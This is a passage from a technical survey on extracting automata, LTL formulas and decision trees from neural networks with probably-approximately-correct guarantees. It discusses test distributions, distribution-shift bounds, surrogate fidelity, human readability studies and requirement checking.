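Repeated runs on one network often produce different DFAs, because the random tests return different counterexamples. Mayr ran Bounded-L* 20 times at ε = δ = 0.05 on a poorly trained network, which disagreed with its training automaton on 43 percent of test words. The runs produced six different DFAs, and all reached the cap without passing, although the DFAs' measured disagreement with the network was below 5 percent. On another badly trained network, 20 runs with a cap on query length produced 11 different DFAs with 4 to 27 states, all with measured errors above 5 percent.

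Good training doesn't remove this variation. A network that models an online shop made only one error on 16,000 test words, but extraction still returned six different DFAs with 3 to 13 states. By contrast, 100 runs on a network that had perfectly learned a very simple language all recovered the original automaton.

Two people who follow the same procedure may give different accounts of the same network. The guarantee permits this, since at ε = 0.05 two certified DFAs can differ on up to 10 percent of the words drawn from D. I expect readers to find such disagreement more troubling in an explanation than in a prediction.

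### Searching the network's internal states

Weiss and colleagues also use L* with a recurrent network answering the membership queries, but they use the network's internal state vectors to look for counterexamples. Their method divides the space of these vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a simplified automaton. It then explores this automaton and the DFA proposed by L* side by side, one symbol at a time.

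Sometimes two words lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed DFA. Those two states give different answers on some ending, so the method attaches that ending to both words and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the DFA on either extended word, that word is a counterexample. Otherwise the region has merged two states that the network treats differently, so the method splits it. The search ends when the simplified automaton and the DFA agree everywhere, or when time runs out.

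This works well on small regular languages. In the extended version of the paper (2022), Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 random languages whose DFAs had five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In every setting where the networks reached 100 percent test accuracy, the extracted DFAs matched them on the random test words, including words of 1,000 symbols. Larger DFAs were much harder to extract. For networks that had imperfectly learned ten-state languages over ten symbols, an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run, a single update of the L* table took at least 314 seconds.

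The method gives no ε or δ because its stopping rule compares two approximations of the network with each other, and both can be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by making the first split of the state space finer and adding some test words. When they removed these safeguards, three of the six groups of networks trained on ten-state languages gave DFAs with an average of 1.7 states. The search found no counterexamples, but these DFAs agreed with their networks on only about 55 percent of words. The words the search examines can't provide a bound either, because they are not a random sample from D.

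Each time the internal search accepts a DFA, one can add a guarantee by testing that DFA on fresh random words, using the schedule for repeated attempts. Da Silva and Yovine replaced the internal search entirely with random tests so that their method could work on models other than recurrent networks.

Giving up the internal search has a drawback, as Weiss and colleagues showed with two networks trained on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. They gave the internal search and a random search 400 seconds each. The random search tried up to 1,000 words of each length, with every symbol equally likely, until it found a counterexample.

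| Network type | Nesting depth reached, internal / random | Agreement on training words, internal / random |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 / 2 | 99.98% / 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8 / 3 | 99.98% / 94.19% |

GRU and LSTM are two common designs of recurrent network. The internal search took at most 14 seconds to find each counterexample, whereas the random search took 231.5 seconds to find its third one for the LSTM. The internal search also found an unbalanced word that the GRU wrongly accepts, which the random search missed.

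Random words rarely contain nested parentheses. The probability that a word of seven random symbols consists of the pattern (()) and three letters is about 46 in a million. If D generates words at random, a DFA that fails on every deeply nested word can still have an error far below ε. The same DFA disagrees with the network much more often on the training words, which contained parentheses nested up to 11 deep.

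## How does the choice of test inputs change the guarantee?

The guarantee holds for every test distribution D if the tester draws the words independently. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* calls D "unknown but fixed", and the tester only needs to be able to sample from it. But each certificate applies only to the D that the tester sampled, so a DFA that passes on random words may still fail on the network's training words.

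### Where test words come from

Many experimenters pick a length uniformly at random and then pick each symbol the same way. This is easy to reproduce, but it gives individual short words a lot of weight. With a two-symbol alphabet and lengths from 1 to 20, each word of length 2 has a probability of 1.25 percent, while each word of length 20 has a probability of about 5 in 100 million.

A random walk adds one symbol at a time and stops with a fixed probability before each step. If that probability is 10 percent, the average word has nine symbols, and only about 27 words in a million reach 100 symbols. The walk can also follow a map of possible moves, such as the links between an online shop's pages, so that it produces only sequences a customer could produce.

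Held-out data and user logs more closely resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. However, testing repeated attempts on the same held-out data weakens the guarantee. Logs record the inputs of past users, so a certificate based on them may not apply to users who arrive after a redesign.

A model that produces text can supply its own test inputs. These inputs test the surrogate on what the model writes, which may differ from what people send the model. If the surrogate is supposed to describe which sequences the model produces, these tests also can't reveal that it is too permissive, because an automaton that accepts every sequence would pass them all.

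Testers can also limit D to a region the user selects, draw trees instead of sequences, as da Silva and Yovine do, or draw small variations of one input.

### An automaton that rejects everything

Suppose a model accepts exactly the balanced strings over the symbols ( and ). There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of length 20, and the number of balanced ones is

$$\frac{1}{11}\binom{20}{10} = 16{,}796$$

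or 1.6 percent. If D is uniform over all strings of this length, an automaton that rejects everything has an error of 1.6 percent, so it meets ε = 0.05. It passes a test of 60 words with a probability of 38 percent, and the resulting certificate is true. As an explanation the automaton is worthless, because it is wrong about every string that the model accepts.

A test that tolerates some disagreements doesn't help. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) describes such a test for automata that can store data values. With a target agreement of 95 percent, a margin of 2 percent and a failure probability of 5 percent, the test requires 3,745 words and allows 187 disagreements. The automaton that rejects everything would pass, with about 60 disagreements.

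Longer strings make the problem worse:

| Length | Share of balanced strings | Chance that "reject everything" passes 60 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1% | 8% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 38% |
| 40 | 0.60% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 91% |

With two types of bracket, only about 16 in a million strings of length 20 are balanced. Rejecting every string would therefore satisfy even ε = 0.00005, the strictest tolerance Mayr and colleagues used.

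L* would not propose this automaton, because its first membership query is the empty string, which is balanced. But it can propose one that is almost as bad. If we replace a with ( and b with ) in the run for (ab)* above, every membership answer is also correct for balanced brackets. L* therefore produces the same three-state DFA, which accepts the empty string, (), ()() and so on, but no nested string. If D picks a length from 1 to 20 and then uniform symbols, this DFA has an error of about 1.7 percent.

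Automata that reject everything also turn up in practice. Weiss and colleagues tried an older extraction method, which groups the network's internal states into clusters, on their network for email addresses. Even with up to 100 clusters, it returned such an automaton. Random strings are unlikely to expose this error, since fewer than 2 in a million end in .com, .net or .co. followed by two letters. When they ran L* on the same network, they found no counterexample in 400 seconds of random testing beyond the one they had supplied.

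An obvious response is to test on a half-and-half mix of balanced and unbalanced strings. The next table compares the two distributions for strings of length 20. Every DFA except the first handles brackets correctly up to some nesting depth and rejects anything deeper.

| Automaton | States | Error, uniform strings | Error, half balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 1 | 1.60% | 50.0% |
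| Correct to depth 2 | 4 | 1.55% | 48.5% |
| Correct to depth 4 | 6 | 0.66% | 20.7% |
| Correct to depth 5 | 7 | 0.26% | 8.2% |
| Correct to depth 6 | 8 | 0.07% | 2.3% |

At ε = 0.05, all five meet the tolerance on uniform strings, and only the last one does on the mix.

The mix doesn't determine which unbalanced strings to use. Half of all strings begin with ), so a DFA can reject those at the first symbol. For languages whose accepted words are rare, Weiss and colleagues generated accepted words with a function written for the purpose, then altered up to nine characters to get rejected ones. These near misses are much harder to classify than random strings, and a certificate based on them applies to yet another distribution.

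### From one distribution to another

Suppose a tester has a certificate for D, but users will draw their inputs from a different distribution Q. Let B be the set of words on which the surrogate and the model disagree, so that the error under D is the total probability D(B). If no word is more than ρ times as likely under Q as under D, then

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \sum_{w\in B} Q(w) \;\le\; \sum_{w\in B}\rho\, D(w) \;=\; \rho\,\mathrm{err}_D \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon$$

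Another bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and D assign to any set of words:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,Q) = \max_A |Q(A)-D(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_w |Q(w)-D(w)|$$

Since B is one such set, the error under Q is at most ε + TV(D, Q). Both bounds keep the original confidence, and the smaller one applies. Here they are for a certificate with ε = 0.05:

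| Change from D to Q | ρ | TV | ρε | ε + TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mobile sessions rises from 20% to 40% | 2 | 0.20 | 10% | 25% |
| 1% of sessions are of a kind that D never produces | no limit | 0.01 | empty | 6% |
| 20 symbols, chance of ( rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 38 | 0.34 | empty | 39% |
| 100 symbols, same change | 83 million | 0.69 | empty | 74% |
| 20 symbols, uniform to half balanced | 31 | 0.48 | empty | 53% |

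(The first row assumes that mobile sessions themselves look the same as before, and likewise for the others.)

The ratio bound is empty once ρ reaches 1/ε, which is 20 here, because it then allows an error rate of 100 percent. Long sequences reach this point after very small changes, since the ratios for the individual symbols multiply. The total variation bound becomes empty at a distance of 0.95. The last row shows that this bound can't be improved in general. The automaton that rejects everything has an error of 1.6 percent on uniform strings, and adding the distance of 48.4 percent gives exactly its 50 percent error on the mix.

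With enough extra tests, the ratio bound can still guarantee a small error. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percent on the half-balanced mix by sampling uniform strings, the tester needs a tolerance of 0.05/31.2, which requires 1,871 words instead of 60. The change in 100-symbol strings requires about 5 billion. More tests do not reduce the distance term in the other bound.

Both bounds also require knowing how Q relates to D. Testers know this when they design both distributions, but rarely when D is last year's log and Q is next year's traffic. Estimating ρ or the distance from samples is infeasible for long sequences without further assumptions, because most sequences appear at most once.

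### Tests guided by the automaton

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues use the proposed DFA to decide where to look for counterexamples. Each test moves to an existing DFA state and then explores at random from there. The method needs only black-box access, but it gives no ε or δ because the distribution of the test words changes with every new DFA.

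Muškardin (2024) later revisits these experiments in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, comparing guided tests with random tests on Angluin's schedule. The random tests used lengths from 4 to 20, uniform symbols, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. On a network trained on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, they found two counterexamples, after 8 and 2,163 words, and then certified the DFA. Guided tests found six more counterexamples to the certified DFA, taking 15 to 354 tests for each. A version that favors symbols leading to a different state needed at most 14 tests per counterexample.

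The six counterexamples from the general version don't contradict the certificate. They are all balanced words nested three deep. Only about 6 in a million words drawn from D are balanced and nested that deeply, so random testing would have to draw about 170,000 words to find one. The certificate's ε = 0.001 allows 1,000 disagreements per million words.

The difference was larger on a network trained on the third Tomita grammar, one of seven small languages often used as benchmarks. Both methods reached the five-state DFA of the training language. Random tests then needed 33,929 words to find a counterexample, while guided tests needed 1,428. (At ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the third test on Angluin's schedule has only 6,685 words, so this run must have used a stricter setting.) After that, the guided tests needed between 4 and 124 words to find each new counterexample. In another comparison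 on the same grammar, the random tests accepted the five-state DFA, while guided testing led to one with 3,945 states.

Muškardin treats the larger automaton as more accurate because L* adds states only when the network's outputs require them. The extra states show that five states can't fully describe the network's behavior, and the larger automaton is useful for finding the network's mistakes. But it doesn't necessarily match the network more often on any particular distribution of inputs, and with 3,945 states it is too large for anyone to read. The five-state DFA may well be the better explanation for someone who wants to know how the network treats typical inputs. Muškardin's warning about a "false sense of security" applies when nobody knows what typical inputs are.

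Held-out data, like random words, can miss counterexamples. Muškardin also entered a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from trained networks. For one network, an 18-state DFA had an error rate of 0.0002 percent on the organisers' hidden data, but stronger tests found many counterexamples to it. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a search guided by a required property finds misclassified inputs faster than random sampling.

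### Surrogates outside the data used to build them

The examples so far concern rare words, but a surrogate can also fail on a whole class of ordinary inputs that its builder left out. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They built their surrogates from the model's internals, which requires more than black-box access, but they compared the surrogates' predictions with the original model's as a black-box tester would.

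Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types and nesting up to depth 10. An attention layer weights earlier symbols by comparing vectors called keys and queries. The researchers took these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which they varied most. The resulting surrogate, using four of the 32 dimensions, agreed with the original model nearly 100 percent of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, the surrogate often gave different answers from the original, which was still almost perfect.

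A surrogate can also be more accurate than the model it explains. When Friedman and colleagues forced a model to attend to a single earlier symbol at each step, the simplified version matched the original on everything except sequences nested more deeply than in training. It was slightly more accurate on those, so someone relying on it would overestimate the original model's accuracy.

They found a similar gap in models that predict the next character of Java code. The surrogates' agreement with these models was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case came from simplifying a single attention component involved in repeating earlier words, which reduced agreement on such words to 75 percent for Java and as low as 61 percent for the unseen languages. But deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, so a new distribution doesn't always make a surrogate less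 accurate.

More recent work on larger models supports the same conclusion. A circuit is a part of a model's network that is supposed to carry out a task on its own. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted circuits from variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people instead of three, and tested each circuit on the other variant. They scored each circuit by the fraction of the full model's preference for the right answer that it reproduced. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. One circuit for recalling which object is in a box scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the prompt and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

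Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the surrogate on a wider range of data might close some of these gaps, though it could still miss features the model represents only weakly. Experiments by Rai and colleagues give this some support. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, while a circuit extracted from an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. However, most of the mixed-task circuit's connections came from the two separate circuits, so its good match on both tasks is not evidence of a common mechanism.

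### Stratified, weighted and structured tests

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, such as short and long sequences or accepted and rejected ones, and tests each group separately. If the surrogate makes no errors on 60 fresh words from each group, then with 95 percent confidence its error is at most 5 percent in every group. The tester doesn't need to divide δ among the groups, because a surrogate with a larger error in some group can be falsely certified only if it passes that group's test. The overall error is also at most 5 percent, whatever the proportions of the groups, because it is a weighted average of the group errors. The guarantee assumes that inputs within each group have the same distribution in use as in the test.

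It also assumes that the tester can find members of every group. With black-box access, the tester can draw random strings and keep those that the model accepts. Collecting 60 balanced strings of length 20 this way takes about 3,700 queries with one type of bracket and about 3.8 million with two.

Importance weighting draws words from one distribution and corrects the count to estimate the error under another:

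$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{Q(w_j)}{D(w_j)}\,\mathbf{1}[S(w_j)\ne M(w_j)]$$

Here the indicator is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The tester must know the ratio Q/D for each sampled word, and D must be able to produce every word that Q can.

Weighting reduces the number of test strings needed when the tester guesses correctly where the errors are. To estimate the error on uniform strings of the DFA that is correct to depth 4, we can draw from the half-balanced mix and weight each balanced string by 0.032. This gives the same precision as drawing uniformly, with about one thirty-ninth as many strings. If the errors were instead rare and all on unbalanced strings, which have a weight of 1.97, the mix would need about twice as many strings as drawing uniformly.

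Structured test suites don't rely on a distribution over inputs. The W-method takes a word leading to each state of the proposed automaton, follows it with every sequence up to a fixed length, and adds endings that distinguish the states. If the real system has at most k more states than the automaton and passes every test, the automaton matches it exactly. The number of tests grows exponentially with k.

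*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) shows how badly the assumption can fail, though it tested software rather than neural networks. On one benchmark program, L* with a deep W-method suite found 25 states after 246 million queries and 13 hours. Another learner, helped by a fuzzer (a program that mutates inputs to provoke new behaviour), found 334 states in 21 seconds with 16,731 queries. On some programs, however, the structured tests found errors that the fuzzer missed. For a neural network, the only available limit on the number of states may be as useless as the 2^1600 mentioned earlier.

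A tester who uses guided or structured tests can still get a certificate by finishing with a fresh random test from D, as with the search of a network's internal states. The guided or structured tests can only reject a surrogate, so they don't increase the chance of a false certificate. But they may lead L* to build automata with thousands of states.

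## Can a more readable explanation carry the same guarantee?

Random testing uses only a surrogate's answers, so it can certify a logical formula or a decision tree in the same way as an automaton. Formulas and trees may be easier to read than a DFA with hundreds of states, but finding them requires a different search algorithm, which can be slower than L* or fail where L* succeeds.

### Reading LTL

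An LTL formula is built from the symbols of the alphabet using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four operators that refer to positions in the word. X(p) means that p holds at the next position, F(p) that it holds now or at some later position, and G(p) that it holds now and at every later position. The formula p U q means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every position until then. A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the word's first symbol.

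| Formula | In English | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(a) | the word contains an a | cba | cbb |
| G(a → X(b)) | every a is followed at once by b | cabb | cba |
| F(a ∧ X(G(b))) | at some point there is an a, and only b's come after it | cabb | cabc |

The second formula rejects cba because X(b) requires a next symbol, and the word ends with a.

Ghosh and Neider prefer LTL to automata because a DFA describes how to compute a language, while a formula describes what the language is. However, LTL can express fewer languages than DFAs can. For example, no LTL formula can check whether a word contains an even number of a's, though a two-state DFA can.

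### From a region to a formula

Ghosh and Neider's program, LEXR ("LTL explains RNNs"), explains a network M inside a region that the user selects with a formula ψ. It looks for a formula φ that accepts exactly those words in the region that the network accepts:

$$L(\varphi) = L(M) \cap L(\psi)$$

1. The user chooses ψ, ε and δ.
2. A constraint solver finds the smallest formula that fits all the counterexamples collected so far.
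3. LEXR tests this formula on fresh random words, using Angluin's schedule for repeated attempts.
4. If the formula gives a wrong answer on some word, LEXR stores that word with the right answer and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it returns the formula.

The size of a formula is the number of its distinct parts. For example, F(a) ∧ F(b) has size 5 because its parts are a, b, F(a), F(b) and the whole formula. For a given size n, LEXR builds a set of yes/no constraints that has a solution exactly when some formula of size at most n fits the examples. It gets the formula from the solution and uses binary search to find the smallest n for which a solution exists.

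For the network trained on "contains an a" and the region F(b), the words that contain a b, the solver starts with no examples and might propose "false", which accepts nothing. The word ab is a counterexample. The formula a ("the word starts with a") fits ab but accepts acc, which lies outside the region. F(b) fits both examples but accepts bc, which the network rejects. After further counterexamples, LEXR arrives at F(a) ∧ F(b).

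### When the search stops

Ghosh and Neider prove that LEXR's formulas have the PAC guarantee, but the proof covers only runs in which some formula passes its test. *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020), a companion paper about models with numeric inputs, states this condition in the theorem itself: "if our framework terminates".

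They also describe two settings in which the search must end. In one, the user allows only finitely many formulas. Each counterexample rules out the current formula for good, so the search either finds a formula that passes or runs out of candidates and reports that no explanation exists. (That report concerns exact explanations. One of the rejected formulas may well have been within the tolerance.)

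In the other setting, the solver always returns the first fitting formula in a fixed order. LEXR comes close to this by always returning a smallest fitting formula. If some formula of size 8 describes the network exactly inside the region, LEXR never proposes a larger one, and only finitely many formulas have size 8 or less.

If no formula is exact, the search may go on forever, as it may with DFAs. LEXR therefore has a time limit, after which it returns its last formula without a certificate.

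### Why "false" can explain a rare region

LEXR measures error as a share of all inputs drawn from D, not as a share of the region. If the region's probability is below ε, the formula "false" is within the tolerance no matter what the network does there. Neider and Ghosh ignore errors outside the region, but they too weight the errors inside it by D, so their definition has the same weakness. In general, the certificate implies only that

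$$\text{error inside the region} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Pr_D[\psi]}$$

For a region that contains 20 percent of the inputs, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 25 percent inside it.

Suppose that D picks a length from 1 to 10 and then uniform symbols from {a, b, c}, and that the network accepts every word with an a. In each region below, "false" is wrong about every single word:

| Region: words that start with | Probability | Chance that "false" passes the first test (74 words) | Draws needed for 74 words inside |
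|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 10% | 0.04% | 740 |
| aaa | 3.0% | 11% | 2,500 |
| aaaa | 0.86% | 53% | 8,600 |
| aaaaaa | 0.07% | 95% | 108,000 |

In the last three rows, the certificate would even be true. The preference for small formulas worsens the problem, because no formula is smaller than "false".

This can be fixed by drawing the test words from the region. The last column gives the number of draws needed if we sample from D and discard words outside ψ. These draws take little computation because a program can check ψ without running the model, which is needed only for the 74 words that remain. If D has a simple formula, as here, a program can sample from the region directly, without discarding any words. It converts ψ into a DFA, counts how many ways each partial word can be completed inside the region, and picks each next symbol in proportion to that count. Direct sampling isn't possible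 with logged data, and a rare region may have fewer than 74 entries.

### Formulas against automata

Ghosh and Neider compared LEXR with Mayr and Yovine's L*-based extraction, which they adapted to handle regions. They used ε = δ = 0.05, a limit of 400 seconds and 250 repetitions. The averages for two of their networks are:

| Network trained on | Region | Formula: size, accuracy, time | DFA: states, accuracy, time |
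|---|---|---|---|
| F(a) | all words | 2.0, 100%, 3.1 s | 2.0, 100%, 0.3 s |
| F(a) | F(b) | 5.0, 100%, 13.5 s | 27.3, 98.5%, 218 s |
| F(a) | no words ("false") | 1.0, 100%, 0.9 s | 80.9, 44.7%, timed out |
| F(a ∧ X(b)) | all words | 5.0, 100%, 16.0 s | 3.0, 100%, 0.4 s |
| F(a ∧ X(b)) | F(c) | 6.9, 56.9%, timed out | 43.7, 99.0%, 382 s |

The last row shows LEXR's clearest failure. The expected answer, F(c) ∧ F(a ∧ X(b)), has size 8, and the solver ran out of time while still trying slightly smaller formulas. Ghosh and Neider suspect that it would have succeeded with more time. The formula LEXR returned was short and readable, but its accuracy was little better than chance. The DFA was accurate but hard to read.

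Ghosh and Neider conclude that formulas are about as accurate as DFAs and much smaller. The accuracy figures support this only in part, and the size figures look unreliable. When the region is empty, every membership query gets the answer "no". L* then proposes a one-state DFA that rejects everything, which is correct, so an average of 80.9 states points to a fault in the adapted program. Ghosh and Neider's suggested explanation, that some languages may be easier to learn as formulas than as DFAs, can hardly apply to the empty language. The correct DFAs for the regions F(b) and F(c) have four and six states, far fewer than the 27.3 and 43.7 in the table. In the two rows that cover all words, where the extraction needed no adapting, the DFAs are no larger than the formulas and took much less time.

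For a network trained on balanced parentheses, LEXR reached 100 percent accuracy in nine of twelve regions. In six of these the right answer is "false", and in the other three the network accepts only words without any parentheses. In the remaining three regions, which contain words with matched parentheses, LEXR always timed out and averaged 54 percent accuracy. This is expected, because LTL cannot express balance at every depth.

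### What a formula can reveal about a faulty network

LEXR did better at exposing the network that had scored 100 percent on its test set without fully learning "every a is followed at once by b". For all words, it returned

$$G\big(X(c\;U\;b)\;U\;(b \lor c)\big)$$

With some work, one can show that this is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), or in English, "after every a, only c's may come before the next b". The counterexample from testing, which begins abcabac, fits this description, since its third a is followed by c and then b. The formula suggests that the network mistakenly allows c's between an a and its b.

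However, the formulas LEXR returned for other regions of the same network suggest otherwise. For words that contain an a, it returned a formula that allows extra a's before the b but no c's. For words that start with b, it returned the original rule. All of these formulas passed their tests, but with ε = 0.05 each may still be wrong in exactly the details a reader would find interesting. Submitting short words such as acb and aab to the network would help settle the matter.

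Ghosh and Neider found a similar fault in a network that recognizes email addresses with 99.97 percent test accuracy. An address may not start with a digit, but when they tested the region of words that do, they found several that the network accepted. Selecting a region helps here because it directs attention to a requirement, even when the resulting formula is a poor summary.

### Decision trees for language models

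A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, so a reader can follow the steps behind any prediction. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) uses these trees to study gender bias in four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in a blank in a sentence. Each sentence stated a person's occupation and when and where they were born, and the model had to choose "he" or "she" for the blank.

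The researchers encoded each sentence as 22 zeros and ones, one for each of the five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations, so a question in the tree might be "is the occupation nurse?". Their algorithm, TREPAC, has the model label a random sample of sentences, grows a tree on that sample, and stops when the tree misclassifies at most k sentences or reaches a size limit.

Because TREPAC judges the tree on the sentences it was fitted to, the guarantee needs the finite-class bound, which Ozaki and colleagues extend to allow k errors:

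$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k$$

They assume that some tree in H matches the model exactly. The bound holds even if no such tree exists, but the algorithm may then never get down to k errors.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires too few examples when k = 0. With two candidate trees and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires 14 examples, while the standard bound requires 74. A tree with an error just above 5 percent would agree with the model on all 14 about 49 percent of the time, not the permitted 5 percent. The proof mistakenly treats ε as at least as large as ε^0, which is 1. The mistake matters little in the experiments, where ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Given the researchers' count of possible trees, the exact binomial distribution shows that their samples were large enough.

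These samples ranged from 124 sentences, for trees with three questions and no errors, to 546, for trees with 18 questions and up to 15 errors. But the template allows only 5 · 9 · 8 = 360 sentences, so an auditor could submit all of them and know the tree's error exactly, with no ε or δ. Random sampling would be more useful for a template with many more combinations.

The tolerance is also loose for a study of bias. If all sentences are equally likely, ε = 0.2 allows a tree to be wrong about 72 of them. Each occupation appears in 45 sentences, so a tree could misdescribe how the model treats every sentence about nurses and still meet the tolerance.

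The trees showed that occupation was the most important feature, in line with an earlier study that extracted if-then rules from the same models. In that study, the most frequent rule was "nurse → female" (0.50), followed by "industrialist → male" (0.18) and "footballer → male" (0.16). Trees with three questions were easy to read but made errors on their samples, and only trees with 18 questions fitted the samples of all four models perfectly.

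### Does small mean understandable?

Ghosh and Neider measure readability by size, as most of this literature does. Their formula for the faulty network shows one limit of this measure. The formulas G(X(c U b) U (b ∨ c)) and G(a → X(c U b)) mean the same and both have size 7, so minimising size does not favour either one, although the second is much easier to put into English.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers who knew LTL to translate short formulas into English. About 23 percent of the students' translations and 15 percent of the researchers' were wrong. Many readers thought that p U q can hold even if q never happens. Others read an "always" into a formula about the first symbol, taking it as a claim about every symbol.

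LEXR uses a version of LTL for finite words. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested how well people understand this version in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Students who had learned LTL described 16 percent of the formulas incorrectly, and people recruited through a research symposium on the subject got 20 percent wrong. Novices working with standard LTL got 39 to 48 percent wrong. The first two groups found it much easier to check a formula against one given sequence, with error rates of 2 to 8 percent.

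A common mistake in the 2022 study was to attach a correct condition to the wrong position. Ghosh and Neider seem to make the same mistake in the email experiment. They explain a formula with five nested X operators as a condition on the fifth symbol, but it applies to the sixth, which is five steps after the first.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a harder task. Participants read rules for a team in a game of capture the flag and judged whether every plan that follows the rules would win. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include time limits and measurements. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to approve rules that allowed the team to lose, and those familiar with formal methods were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

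Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees, and no significant effect of a formula's length or depth. These results give little support to the idea that a small formula is readable simply because it is small. Size may still matter, because all the formulas were fairly short and accuracy did fall slightly as they grew. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claim temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

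These experiments concern formulas, and similar experiments on extracted automata would be useful. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) assumes that even an automaton's decisions need explaining, although many researchers offer automata as explanations.

The theorems in this section do not guarantee that a person understands the surrogate. If a formula is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, a reader who misunderstands it could be wrong on any fraction of them. But one could test the reader in the same way as a surrogate, by letting them study the formula and then predict the model's answers to fresh words drawn from D. The resulting bound applies to the reader's error as long as they keep interpreting the formula the same way.

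## Can the method show whether a model meets a requirement?

A developer may only need to know whether a model can break a particular rule, such as "no customer pays for an empty cart". Let P be the set of words that the rule allows. The model's violations are the words that it accepts and the rule forbids:

$$V = \{\, w \in \Sigma^* : M(w) = 1 \text{ and } w \notin P \,\}$$

The model meets the requirement if V is empty. Requirements of this kind only limit what a model may accept, so a model that rejects every word meets them all. Checking that a model accepts everything it should means looking instead for words in P that the model rejects.

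### Two routes

One way is to extract a surrogate and check it against the rule. If both are DFAs, an algorithm can run them side by side and look for a word that the surrogate accepts and the rule forbids. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* does this for ordinary software, using a DFA that approximates which sequences of branching decisions a program can follow. If the check finds no forbidden word, the surrogate's ε also bounds the probability of a violation, as explained earlier. If it finds one, the surrogate may have misclassified the word, so the tester still has to check whether the model accepts it.

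In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) use L\* to learn V directly, without a surrogate. The tester answers yes to a membership query if the model accepts the word and the rule forbids it. The random tests compare the proposed DFA with answers computed the same way.

This on-the-fly check needs only yes-or-no outputs from the model and the rule, so the rule can be a few lines of code, a grammar or another neural network, even if no DFA can express it. The first route instead needs a procedure for comparing the surrogate with the rule.

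Mayr and colleagues used the on-the-fly check to compare their network for one type of bracket with the grammar of balanced brackets, and found no violation. They point out that no program can decide, for every DFA and every context-free grammar, whether the grammar covers all the words the DFA accepts. But a program can decide this for deterministic context-free languages, a simpler class that includes balanced brackets, so the first route was possible here too. The on-the-fly check has a clearer advantage when the rule is another network.

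### What each outcome proves

Suppose the search returns a DFA that rejects every word, and this DFA has passed its random test. It disagrees with V exactly on the words in V, so its disagreement error is the probability of a violation. With confidence at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_{w\sim D}[\,w \in V\,] \le \varepsilon$$

If the DFA accepts at least one word, it has an accepting state. L\* makes a state accepting only if the membership query for that state's prefix returned yes, so the model accepted that prefix and the rule forbids it. This proves that a violation exists. The proof does not depend on ε or δ, and it holds even if the search later hits a limit and the DFA fails its test. The DFA may also accept words that are not violations, because it only approximates V, but every 1 in the observation table records a real violation.

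An empty result, meaning a DFA that rejects every word, gives no stronger guarantee than a plain random test. L\* always proposes a DFA that fits all the answers so far, so it never proposes an empty one after seeing a violation. An empty result can therefore come only from the first test, when L\* has tried the empty word and each single symbol, and the tester has drawn m random words without finding a violation. Those m random words give the same bound, ln(1/δ)/m, without running L\*. Learning helps when there is a violation, because L\* then builds a description of the failures.

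A check can also return an empty result when the network does violate the requirement. Mayr and colleagues checked the network for two types of bracket five times against its own grammar, at ε = δ = 0.005. Judging by the reported times and test sizes, four runs ended within milliseconds with an empty result, and the fifth found a violation. If about 1.5 random words in 10,000 are violations, a test of 1,476 words finds one about a fifth of the time. All four certificates would then be true, even though the network breaks the rule.

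### The cruise controller

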